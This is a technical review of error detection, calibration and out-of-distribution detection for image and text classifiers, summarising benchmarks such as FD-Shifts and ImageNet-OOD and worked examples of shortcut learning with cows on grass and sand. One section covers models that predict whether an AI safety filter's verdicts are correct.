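In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise leaves the decision to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage. If *R*ₖ is the error rate among the *k* most confident of *N* answers, then

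AURC = (1/*N*) × (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*_N).

For example, suppose five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The successive error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the AURC is 0.20. Placing both wrong answers last would give 0.13, the lowest possible value for a classifier with two errors in five. The difference of 0.07 is the excess AURC, which measures the quality of the ranking separately from the classifier's accuracy.

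In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used 1,000 labelled images to choose thresholds that guaranteed, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 5% among accepted answers. Using a threshold on entropy, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are, the network accepted 84.8% of the test images and misclassified 2.1% of those. The guarantee covers only the average error rate on images from the same source, not individual images or images from a shifted source, and the experiment included no shifted images.

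*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that withholding low-confidence answers can also hurt groups defined partly by shortcuts. If a classifier is more confident in its wrong answers about cows on sand than in its correct ones, raising the confidence threshold removes the correct answers first. The error rate for that group then rises, even if the overall error rate falls.

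### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Researchers long studied misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective prediction and uncertainty estimation as separate fields, each with its own tests. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) built the FD-Shifts benchmark to compare confidence scores from all four fields by how well they separate a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones. They objected that OOD detection tests reward a score for flagging an unfamiliar image even when the classifier labels it correctly, and for accepting a familiar image even when the classifier gets it wrong.

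The benchmark uses six image collections: wildlife photographs from automatic cameras (iWildCam), cancer tissue (CAMELYON17), everyday objects and animals (BREEDS), CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and house numbers (SVHN). Besides in-distribution images, it covers three types of shift, though not every type for every collection:

- Sub-class shift, in which the images show new varieties of a known class, such as an ape species that was missing from the training data.
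- Corruption, with 15 kinds of damage such as noise or blur, each at five strengths.
- New classes, either in a similar context or in a very different one, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

Jaeger and colleagues compared MSP with entropy and the largest logit. They also averaged these scores over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). They tested ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, and a method by DeVries and Taylor, which all learn a confidence score during training. They also tested Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. They ran most scores on convolutional networks and several on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

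None of the more elaborate scores beat the softmax baselines across the range of shifts. The table gives AURC (lower is better), multiplied by 1,000, for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100.

| Score | In-distribution | Sub-class shift | Corruption | New classes from CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 14.2 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 238 |
| Largest logit | 23.5 | 86.1 | 79.0 | 226 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21.4 | 158 | 83.4 | 219 |

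Maximum softmax probability (MSP) performed best in every setting where the classifier could still be right, while the two scores from OOD detection performed better on new classes. A classifier cannot be right on new classes, even by coincidence, so good performance there is weak evidence that a score can detect coincidentally right answers. MSP's performance under covariate shift is not direct evidence either, because the benchmark measured how well it detects wrong answers.

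"Softmax baseline" covers both plain MSP and MSP averaged over dropout runs, and neither was always better. Averaging reduced the convolutional network's score (lower is better) on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 289 to 269 but raised the vision transformer's score on shifted tissue images from 62.5 to 304. ConfidNet also beat plain MSP on shifted tissue images with a convolutional network, scoring 132 against 143.

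Rounding may have made MSP look worse than it is in some earlier comparisons. At the usual 32-bit precision, the vision transformer's top probability on CIFAR-10 rounded to exactly 1 for 82% of images, which erased the ranking among them. Computing the softmax at 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

### Error detection since FD-Shifts

Plain softmax confidence (MSP) has remained hard to beat. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared 19 existing scores, including MSP, with their own method, CANARY. They used five networks trained on ImageNet and 77 shifted test sets for each, including corrupted images, drawings and other renditions, and unusually hard natural photographs. Used alone, scores based on internal features did worse than MSP on average. On a vision transformer, a nearest-neighbour distance designed for OOD detection had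 an AUROC of 0.49, about the same as guessing, while MSP reached 0.85.

Shin and Kim explain why confidence can miss relevant information. The vision transformer describes each image with 768 internal features, which MSP reduces to one number. Near any image, a small change to the features in any of 767 independent directions leaves MSP almost unchanged. CANARY uses some of the information that MSP discards. It removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most, measures the distance between what remains and correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines that distance with MSP.

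CANARY's excess AURC was as good as or better than MSP's in 382 of 385 comparisons, but the average gains were small. AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 on the vision transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 on the network where MSP was weakest. A score based on distance to the boundary between classes did slightly better than CANARY on CIFAR-100.

The method cannot detect an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class. It would probably also miss many coincidentally right answers, just as a trusted set of cows on grass can fail because another cow on grass would look typical.

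*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposed a new error detector for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but plain softmax confidence did best on the hard natural photographs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) evaluated pairs of scores, one for OOD inputs and one for errors, each with its own threshold. Evaluating methods this way can change which one ranks first. However, the measure uses the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, so it gives an optimistic bound on what a user could achieve without labels for the new data.

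### Calibration under shift

A classifier that is well calibrated on familiar data can be badly calibrated on other data. Shao, Yang and Ren (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, found that temperature scaling and two other methods left many wrong answers with high confidence. Their alternative, which added an extra class for the classifier's mistakes, worked better but needed labelled examples from the new data source.

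Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, including wildlife photographs, mammograms and retinal images, and tested them under real changes of location, equipment or population. For single classifiers, adding unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images, improved calibration under these shifts most. Temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well as a method designed for shift. The improvement often came with worse calibration on familiar data. For ensembles, which average several classifiers, adding the textures often worsened calibration under shift too.

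A correction that works for one shift may therefore fail on the next. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, in a related setting where a classifier outputs a set of possible labels. If the relation between inputs and labels can change freely, guaranteeing the right thresholds for each class requires labels from the new source, because unlabelled data show only how the inputs have changed.

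### Calibration and shortcuts

A few studies have examined calibration and shortcuts together. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, trained five language models on eight text-classification tasks. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if the words that most influenced it were among those most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. On a news-topic task, all five models had an ECE of about 0.01, yet 92% to 97% of their predictions were shortcut-based by this definition.

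The study concludes that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but the pattern varies by task. On a grammar task, the model with the most shortcut-based predictions had the lowest ECE, but on a question-classification task, the model with the most such predictions had the highest. The study also defines shortcuts so broadly that "awesome" can count as one for positive sentiment, even though the word is good evidence of it. The results show that a model can have low calibration error while relying heavily on words associated with a label, but relying on such words is not the same as being right by coincidence.

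Calibration error can expose a shortcut when the test data include enough cases where the shortcut fails. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) used HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In a typical trap, the second sentence appears in the first but doesn't follow from it, as with "If the dog barked, the cat ran" and "The dog barked". Two models with fewer than a billion parameters got only 16% to 21% of such traps right, and their expected calibration error (ECE) on HANS rose to about 0.18, compared with 0.025 to 0.087 for models with at least three billion parameters. Of the 160 pairs in which the second sentence appears in the first, 86 were traps. A model that always answered that the second sentence follows would have been right on the other 74, so a test containing only those pairs would have hidden the problem.

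*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) treats shortcut learning as a calibration problem. Suppose 90% of training scans with some irrelevant mark show a disease, and 10% of scans without the mark do. Ordinary training builds those rates into the classifier's probabilities. If the disease is equally common in both groups at a new hospital, the classifier will overestimate it in scans with the mark and underestimate it in the others. Recalibrating the groups separately raised the AUROC for recognising disease from 0.23 to 0.73 on cases where the shortcut pointed the wrong way. The correction requires knowing the shortcut and which scans contain it.

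### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels for a new source are often expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy without them. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used the agreement between classifiers, which is the share of inputs on which two classifiers give the same answer. Across many neural networks, accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy on shifted data through a straight line:

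Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + *b*.

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts 50% to 0 and 95% to about 1.64. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows such a line, agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same one, so a user can estimate *a* and *b* from agreement and apply them to accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, the agreement line had *a* = 0.857 and *b* = −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on familiar images, this line predicts 88.6% accuracy on the new ones, compared with 87.9% from the line fitted to true accuracies.

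A refined version of the method had an average error of 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.3 on satellite images. Its errors were about 5 points on the wildlife and tissue collections, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. Users can check without labels whether agreement follows a clear line, which gives some warning when the estimate may be poor.

The method assumes that when a line fits agreement well, accuracy follows the same line. This held for neural networks across the benchmarks, but it could fail if the networks share a shortcut. If every network classified animals by the ground they stood on, the networks might agree as often in a new region as in the old one. The agreement line would then predict unchanged accuracy, even if accuracy fell because many more cows stood on sand.

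Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied shared mistakes directly, by asking pairs of language models to judge the same claims. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both accept the same false claim at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims, both err on 0.5% of those claims when their errors are independent, but on 5% when the less accurate model makes all of the other's mistakes. In the experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models accepted were false. Some shared errors can be detected without labels by looking for contradictions, for instance when both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger. This check misses the error if both models accept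 only the false claim.

Even a perfect estimate of accuracy would describe a group of answers and leave open how the classifier reached any one of them.

### Predicting whether a safety filter is right

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) applied error detection to safety filters, which decide whether text sent to an AI system is harmful or an attempted attack. They trained separate "correctness models" to predict whether a filter's verdict was right, using only the text and the verdict. The experiment covered three filters and 13 datasets. To imitate a shift to unfamiliar traffic, they kept each dataset in turn out of training and used it as the test.

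The filters were right on 58%, 68% and 69% of inputs, averaged over the datasets. The best correctness models used GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in the prompt, and their yes-or-no judgements of whether a verdict was right were correct 84%, 79% and 83% of the time. Smaller models that output probabilities had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.78. Their ECE was at least 0.21, so the probabilities were poor estimates of how often a filter was right.

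Ranking verdicts by these probabilities was still useful. If a user allowed at most 10% of accepted verdicts to be wrong, the best model for each filter accepted between 24% and 36% of verdicts. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using correctness models to rank and withhold verdicts, but not to estimate a filter's overall accuracy.

A correctness model doesn't need information about how the filter works. When there are only two possible labels, deciding whether a verdict is right amounts to choosing the label, so the correctness model is in effect a second filter. Suppose the first filter blocks a request for bomb-making instructions only because it contains the word "bomb". The verdict is correct, and an ideal correctness model would give it a high score.

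### How the metrics treat coincidentally right answers

Every error-detection metric counts a coincidentally right answer as a success. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, 50 are coincidentally right and 750 are right for sound reasons. A detector that flags only the 200 wrong answers has an AUROC of 1. A second detector that also flags the 50 coincidentally right answers has an AUROC of 0.97, because it gives both answers the same score in 10,000 of the 160,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The second detector also has a worse AURC, since withholding a correct answer in place of a wrong one raises the error rate among the remaining answers.

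Someone worried about future shifts might prefer the second detector, but these benchmarks would rank it lower. Ranking it higher would require labels for how the classifier reached each answer. Scores on existing benchmarks therefore don't show whether a method is good at finding coincidentally right answers.

Confidence often falls under distribution shift, so withholding uncertain answers can avoid some that would be right only by coincidence. But the size of the fall doesn't reliably match the drop in accuracy. Baek and colleagues tested average confidence as an estimate of accuracy and found average errors of 2.9 percentage points on satellite images and 13.3 on cancer tissue.

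A fall in confidence can also affect the wrong answers. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence for "cow" over "camel", with 3 points for a clearly visible cow's body, 2 for grass and −2 for sand. The softmax function converts the total into a confidence:

| Photograph of a cow | Total | Confidence in "cow" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear body on grass | 5 | 0.99 | soundly right |
| Hidden body on grass | 2 | 0.88 | coincidentally right |
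| Clear body on sand | 1 | 0.73 | soundly right |

The classifier's confidence falls when the cow's body is hidden and only the grass suggests a cow. It falls further when the cow is clearly visible on sand, because the background shortcut now counts against the correct answer. Any confidence threshold that rejects the first answer, which is right only by coincidence, therefore also rejects the second, which is based on the cow itself.

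## Benchmark studies of out-of-distribution detection

Low confidence can be a warning that an answer is unreliable, and so can an input that differs from the training data. OOD detectors score that difference, and most compute the score from the logits or internal features of an already trained classifier. None of the studies in this section counted coincidentally right answers, but several show how detectors respond to backgrounds and other features irrelevant to the label.

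### Energy scores

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88, and so do logits of 10 and 8. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also reflects their overall size. If the classifier's logits for an input *x* are *f*₁ to *f*_K, the energy is

*E*(*x*) = −*T* ln(*e*^(*f*₁/*T*) + … + *e*^(*f*_K/*T*)).

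At temperature *T* = 1, the negative energy is 2.13 for logits of 2 and 0, and 10.13 for logits of 10 and 8. The detector flags inputs whose negative energy is below a threshold. Training tends to raise the negative energy of the training examples, so a low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

In one comparison, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The negative energies were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11. Liu and colleagues also reported the FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Using energy instead of confidence lowered the average FPR95 over six collections of OOD images from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six collections.

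Newer detectors still build on this score. *TriScore* (2026) first subtracts each class's average logit on familiar data, because some classes receive larger logits even when the evidence for them is no stronger.

### Distance between features

The other main family of detectors uses the classifier's internal features, usually those from the layer just before the logits. Let *h*(*x*) be the list of features for an input, *μ*_c the average features of class *c* in the training data, and *Σ* the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary around those averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

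*d*(*x*) = min_c (*h*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − *μ*_c).

If the features are uncorrelated, this means dividing each squared difference by that feature's variance and adding the results. A difference of 2 adds 1 to the total for a feature with variance 4, but 16 for a feature with variance 0.25. The distance therefore gives little weight to features that vary widely in the training data.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computed the distance from an input's features to the nearest class at every layer and combined the results with learned weights. Before measuring, it shifted each input slightly towards its nearest class. Researchers can look for unusual internal processing by measuring the same distance from a trusted set.

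### Cows and camels again

Suppose the 1,000 photographs from the new region are hazier than the training photographs, and a detector responds to the haze. It flags all 1,000, which makes it a perfect OOD detector. With either classifier, it rejects 800 right answers and 200 errors. The right answers are sound for the shape classifier and coincidental for the ground classifier, but the detector's flags are the same.

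A detector built on the ground classifier's own features has the opposite fault. Suppose the classifier's only feature is the greenness of the ground, which averages 0.8 for training cows and 0.2 for training camels, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A cow on grass in the new region has a greenness of 0.8 and a distance of 0, so the detector accepts it, along with all the other answers that are right by coincidence. It also accepts a cow on sand, because the greenness matches that of a typical camel. It would flag a cow on bare rock with a greenness of 0.5, which gives a distance of 9.

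Many classifiers use both kinds of feature. The classifier at the end of the previous section added 3 points for a clear cow's body and 2 for grass, and subtracted 2 for sand. Let its logit for "camel" be 0. The body feature is 1 for a clear cow, −1 for a clear camel and 0 for a hidden animal. The ground feature is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. Suppose the training cows average (1, 1) and the camels (−1, −1), with a variance of 0.25 in each feature.

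| Photograph of a cow | Negative energy | Squared distance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear body on grass | 5.01 | 0 | soundly right |
| Hidden body on grass | 2.13 | 4 | coincidentally right |
| Clear body on sand | 1.31 | 16 | soundly right |

Both scores rank the photograph of a clearly visible cow on sand as the least familiar of the three, so any threshold that rejects the coincidentally right answer also rejects the sound answer on this photograph.

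### Model scope

Many engineers want an OOD detector in order to stop a system from acting on wrong answers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that such a detector should then be judged by how well it finds wrong answers. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly:

*D*_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = *Ω*(*x*)},

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and *Ω*(*x*) the true one. Out-of-model-scope detection means flagging every input outside this set. The scope changes when the model does, whereas the usual definition of an OOD input depends only on the task and the training data.

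A brightness experiment illustrates the difference between detecting OOD inputs and detecting errors. A network classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% when the researchers brightened the images by factors of 2, 3 and 4. Given the 10,000 original images and the 10,000 images brightened by a factor of 2, a perfect OOD detector would flag all the brightened ones. It would therefore reject 8,040 correct answers along with 1,960 errors, and it would miss the 630 errors on the originals.

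Guérin and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers as familiar data, and paired each with nine kinds of OOD data:

- three collections of novel classes
- three covariate shifts (brightening by a factor of 3, blurring and pixelation)
- three adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the network fail.

The study used two network designs, for a total of 54 scenarios. The researchers knew where each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count the errors it caught. The detector did best on novel classes, but even there it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the scenarios, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. Under covariate shift and adversarial attack, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

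They then compared six real monitors: softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance, a method called Outside-the-Box, and versions of confidence and energy that first clip unusually large feature values (ReAct). Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the training features and flags inputs whose features fall outside them. It caught the largest share of wrong answers but had no such lead at finding OOD inputs. Someone who wants to catch errors could therefore choose the wrong monitor by relying on a benchmark of OOD detection.

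This target, like others for error detection, counts answers that are right by coincidence as successes, because they lie inside the model's scope. A perfect monitor would therefore accept all 800 of the ground classifier's correct answers.

The paper also recommends leaving misclassified training images out of the data used to build a monitor, which has the same limitation. Doing so raised the share of errors caught by a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. But it removes only images that the classifier got wrong, so an image of a cow that the classifier recognised by its background would stay in the monitor's reference data.

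### What the features leave out

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more fundamental objection, that feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual and logit-based detectors measure how uncertain the classifier's choice of label is, but neither measures whether the input came from a different source. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and those features may not distinguish these classes from other inputs.

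Their clearest example is a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. The researchers then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could flag dogs as out-of-distribution. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely, and the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues built an "oracle" to find out how much of the problem lies in the features themselves. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and, for each OOD collection, trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of OOD images. Ordinary detectors have no OOD examples to learn from. Even with this advantage, the oracle could not clearly separate the hardest collection from ImageNet. The researchers treat its remaining error as irreducible, which is a little too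 strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. But the result shows that part of the difficulty would remain even with a much better scoring formula.

A second source of error is irrelevant features. When the researchers computed Mahalanobis distance using only the combinations of features that best separated familiar images from a given OOD collection, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best features for one collection made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

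Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one reasonable label, which makes a classifier uncertain even though the photographs are familiar. Logit-based detectors therefore distinguished them poorly from novel classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Larger models trained on more data did better, but even a very large one pretrained on internet-scale data had an oracle error of over 5%.

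One alternative is to model the training data directly and flag inputs to which the model assigns a low probability. Li and colleagues show why this can fail even with a perfect model. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs from an equally wide curve centred on 2. Under the familiar curve, −2 and 2 are equally improbable. Yet if familiar and OOD inputs are equally common, 2 is about seven times as likely to be OOD as familiar, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as OOD.

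The argument applies especially to shortcuts. If a classifier's features encode only the ground, then images of a cow, a horse and an empty field have the same features whenever the grass is the same. No detector that relies on those features, not even an oracle, can tell them apart.

### Unfamiliar objects on familiar backgrounds

Ming, Yin and Li (2022), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this case with real networks. They used Waterbirds, a set of images of waterbirds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land, and controlled how often bird and background matched in training. They then showed the networks pictures of water and land without either kind of bird, so the images contained the background shortcut but belonged to neither class.

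When 70% of training birds stood on their matching background, an energy detector accepted 74% of these empty scenes at the usual threshold, compared with 37% of unrelated images, which showed other scenes or house numbers. The table gives the FPR95 for three detectors (lower is better).

| Detector | Water or land without birds | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 74.7% | 47.5% |
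| Energy | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.4% | 0.8% |

Mahalanobis distance detected the unrelated images almost perfectly but accepted more than two thirds of the images that shared the training backgrounds. A benchmark with only unrelated images would not have shown this weakness.

The networks labelled 94% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 81% of the empty land scenes "land bird", so the background alone was usually enough to determine the answer. The bird may also have been enough by itself, so this does not prove that their correct answers were coincidental when a bird was present.

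The evidence that a stronger shortcut makes detection worse is less clear for the empty scenes than for unrelated images. The energy detector accepted 60% of the empty scenes even when background and bird were unrelated in training, so some of the difficulty comes from the scenes' resemblance to the training images. Acceptance rose to 74% with a 70% match and stayed there with a 90% match, but results varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs. For unrelated images, acceptance rose more steadily, from 19% to 37% to 51%.

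Ming and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs of faces. They trained networks to tell grey hair from other colours, using data in which most grey-haired people were men. The networks then classified 86.5% of bald men as having grey hair.

The paper also proves that a shortcut can produce any level of confidence in a simple model. Suppose a linear classifier for two equally common classes relies partly on a shortcut, and an input has no feature that bears on either class. The classifier's probability for the first class is then

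*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*βs*)),

where *s* is the strength of the shortcut in the input and *β* is how heavily the classifier relies on it. A value of 2*βs* = 4.6 gives a probability of 0.99, and doubling *s* raises it to 0.9999. A confidence threshold would accept such an input as readily as a clear photograph of a bird.

### What detectors respond to

Detectors can also raise false alarms about harmless changes. To study this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a set of 31,807 images in 637 new classes, chosen to differ from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in subject but not in style. They took candidates from the larger collection from which the 1,000 classes came, removed classes that overlapped with them, and spent 20 hours choosing among the rest by eye.

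The study compared nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the AUROC for five of the detectors. In the first two columns, a good detector scores new classes as more unfamiliar. In the last column, it must separate correctly classified ImageNet photographs from both misclassified ones and new classes.

| Detector | ImageNet photographs against new classes | Sketches of known classes against new classes | Right answers against errors and new classes |
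|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.869 |
| Largest logit | 0.805 | 0.410 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.399 | 0.831 |
| ViM (features and logits) | 0.798 | 0.318 | 0.825 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.307 | 0.659 |

On ordinary photographs, the best of the newer detectors beat softmax confidence by only 0.009. All the detectors scored below 0.5 on sketches, which means they usually rated a sketch of a known class as less familiar than a photograph of a new class. Softmax confidence was best at separating right answers from the rest, in line with the FD-Shifts results. The largest logit had a small advantage on ordinary photographs only because it gave higher familiarity scores to images that the network had misclassified.

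Zooming in on a photograph can be enough to change these scores. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a network identified an ostrich with a confidence of about 1, and three newer detectors, Energy, ViM and ReAct, rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the network still classified it as an ostrich, with a confidence of 0.98. However, Energy now rated the photograph as more familiar than only 84% of the new-class images, and for ViM and ReAct the figure fell to about 61%.

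Some of this sensitivity doesn't depend on training. On networks with random weights, which had not been trained on any images, seven detectors still tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones, but they scored near chance on the new classes. A detector can therefore flag an image because of simple properties that are unrelated to how the classifier reached its answer.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that the colour of the unfamiliar object also affects these scores. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign using images without ink marks or colour charts, then tested whether 40 detection methods flagged images with these artefacts. Most methods detected an artefact better when it resembled the lesion, although one would expect it to be harder to detect. Mahalanobis distance,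 for example, had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink.

The paper takes its name from an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. To check that colour was the cause, the researchers digitally recoloured the charts, and most methods again did worse when the charts' colours differed from the lesions'. They also trained networks on chest X-rays and added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. Bright squares were easier to detect when the heart appeared bright in the training images, and dark squares became easier to detect when the researchers darkened the hearts before training.

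When the colour of real artefacts did not resemble the lesion, average AUROC fell by 7.1 percentage points for feature-based methods and by 1.5 points for methods based mainly on the network's outputs. The likely reason is that scores such as Mahalanobis distance divide by variance. Colour differences tended to lie along directions in which the training features varied widely, so even a large difference added little to the distance. Removing five colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap, but the researchers needed images with artefacts to find those directions, the same difficulty that Li and colleagues describe.

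The training images contained no ink or charts, so the networks could not have learned them as shortcuts, and the study provides no direct evidence about coincidentally right answers. However, it shows that a detector can miss artefacts that lower accuracy. Purple ink lowered classification accuracy by about 20 percentage points and black ink by 9, and the loss of accuracy across ink colours was only weakly related to how easily Mahalanobis distance detected the ink.

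### Rankings that change with training

Which detector works best also depends on the classifier's training method. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that shared an architecture and training images but were trained differently. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either one alone. Several detectors performed best or nearly best on the standard version of the network, which researchers usually use to develop and test detectors.

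Average detection performance rose with network accuracy up to the standard network's 76%, then declined slightly as accuracy increased further.

Krumpl and colleagues also measured how well each detector separated right from wrong answers on familiar images. Three detectors gave very different results:

| Detector | Right against wrong answers | Right answers against OOD inputs | Wrong answers against OOD inputs |
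|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM compares the statistics of an input's features at many layers with those of the training data. It separated OOD inputs from in-distribution images equally well whether the network had classified those images correctly or not, but it could not distinguish the correctly classified images from the misclassified ones at all. A score that detects OOD inputs well can therefore be useless for detecting classification errors.

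Even the random seed used in training can change how detectors rank. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.31 percentage points, but with house numbers as the OOD data, the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector differed by 50 points between the best and worst runs. That detector could rank first or last of seven, depending on the seed. Changing the train-test split or when training stopped also changed the ranking.

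These results fit the earlier finding that networks with nearly the same accuracy can rely on different features. They also mean that a detector validated on one copy of a classifier may not work on a retrained copy.

### Where "in-distribution" ends

All these benchmarks need a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but researchers have not agreed on one. In the brightness example, nobody can say at what factor a photograph stops being in-distribution. Guérin and colleagues cite work showing that new images almost never lie between training images in the mathematical sense, so even an ordinary test set requires some extrapolation. Anthony and colleagues argue that nobody can fix an absolute boundary in advance, because doing so would presuppose a perfect detector.

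Guérin and colleagues consider calling a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition is unambiguous, but it applies to sets and not to single images. It would also hide correct answers that are coincidental. If the ground matched the animal as often in the new region as in training, a classifier that relies on the ground would stay accurate there, and the region would count as in-distribution.

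Researchers choose the OOD test sets by hand, and their choice can determine the result. Yang and colleagues found an earlier set that counted "pastry dough" as a new class, although ImageNet already has a "dough" class. Another set included "basin", whose photographs often look the same as ImageNet's "lakeside". These sets count accepting such images as an error, even though it is a reasonable decision. A detector's settings raise a similar problem. Anthony and colleagues report each method at its best-performing settings, which someone without labelled OOD images could not identify.

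Test sets also mix novel classes with covariate shift. If the new classes come from a different website or camera, a detector can score well by responding to the style of the images. This may explain why one detector, ASH-B, beat softmax confidence by 0.055 on a collection from another source but fell slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD. The distinction between novel classes and covariate shift can also be unclear. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably just an unusual example of an animal, even though its class is not among the training labels.

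### The case for using detectors

Defenders of OOD detection can point out that correctly flagging an input from a novel class never rejects a correct answer. Detectors can also identify novel classes well when the unfamiliar images don't share the training background, as Mahalanobis distance did in the Waterbirds experiment. Finding new classes is also useful for collecting data.

A flag can also be useful under covariate shift. Accuracy fell on the brightened photographs and on the skin images with purple or black ink, although a flag doesn't establish that an answer is wrong. Most detectors need no retraining and no labels from the new source. Anthony and colleagues note that regulatory guidance in the United States and the European Union also calls for machine-learning systems to handle OOD inputs. For classifiers trained with newer methods, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based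 on distances or feature statistics, because the performance of these detectors depends less on how the classifier was trained.

A similar argument applies to shortcuts, which may stop matching the label when the source changes. If the detector flags many photographs from a new region, its users have a reason to label a sample or run a swap test before relying on the classifier there. The detector only has to respond to the change of region for this use, without identifying which answers are coincidental.

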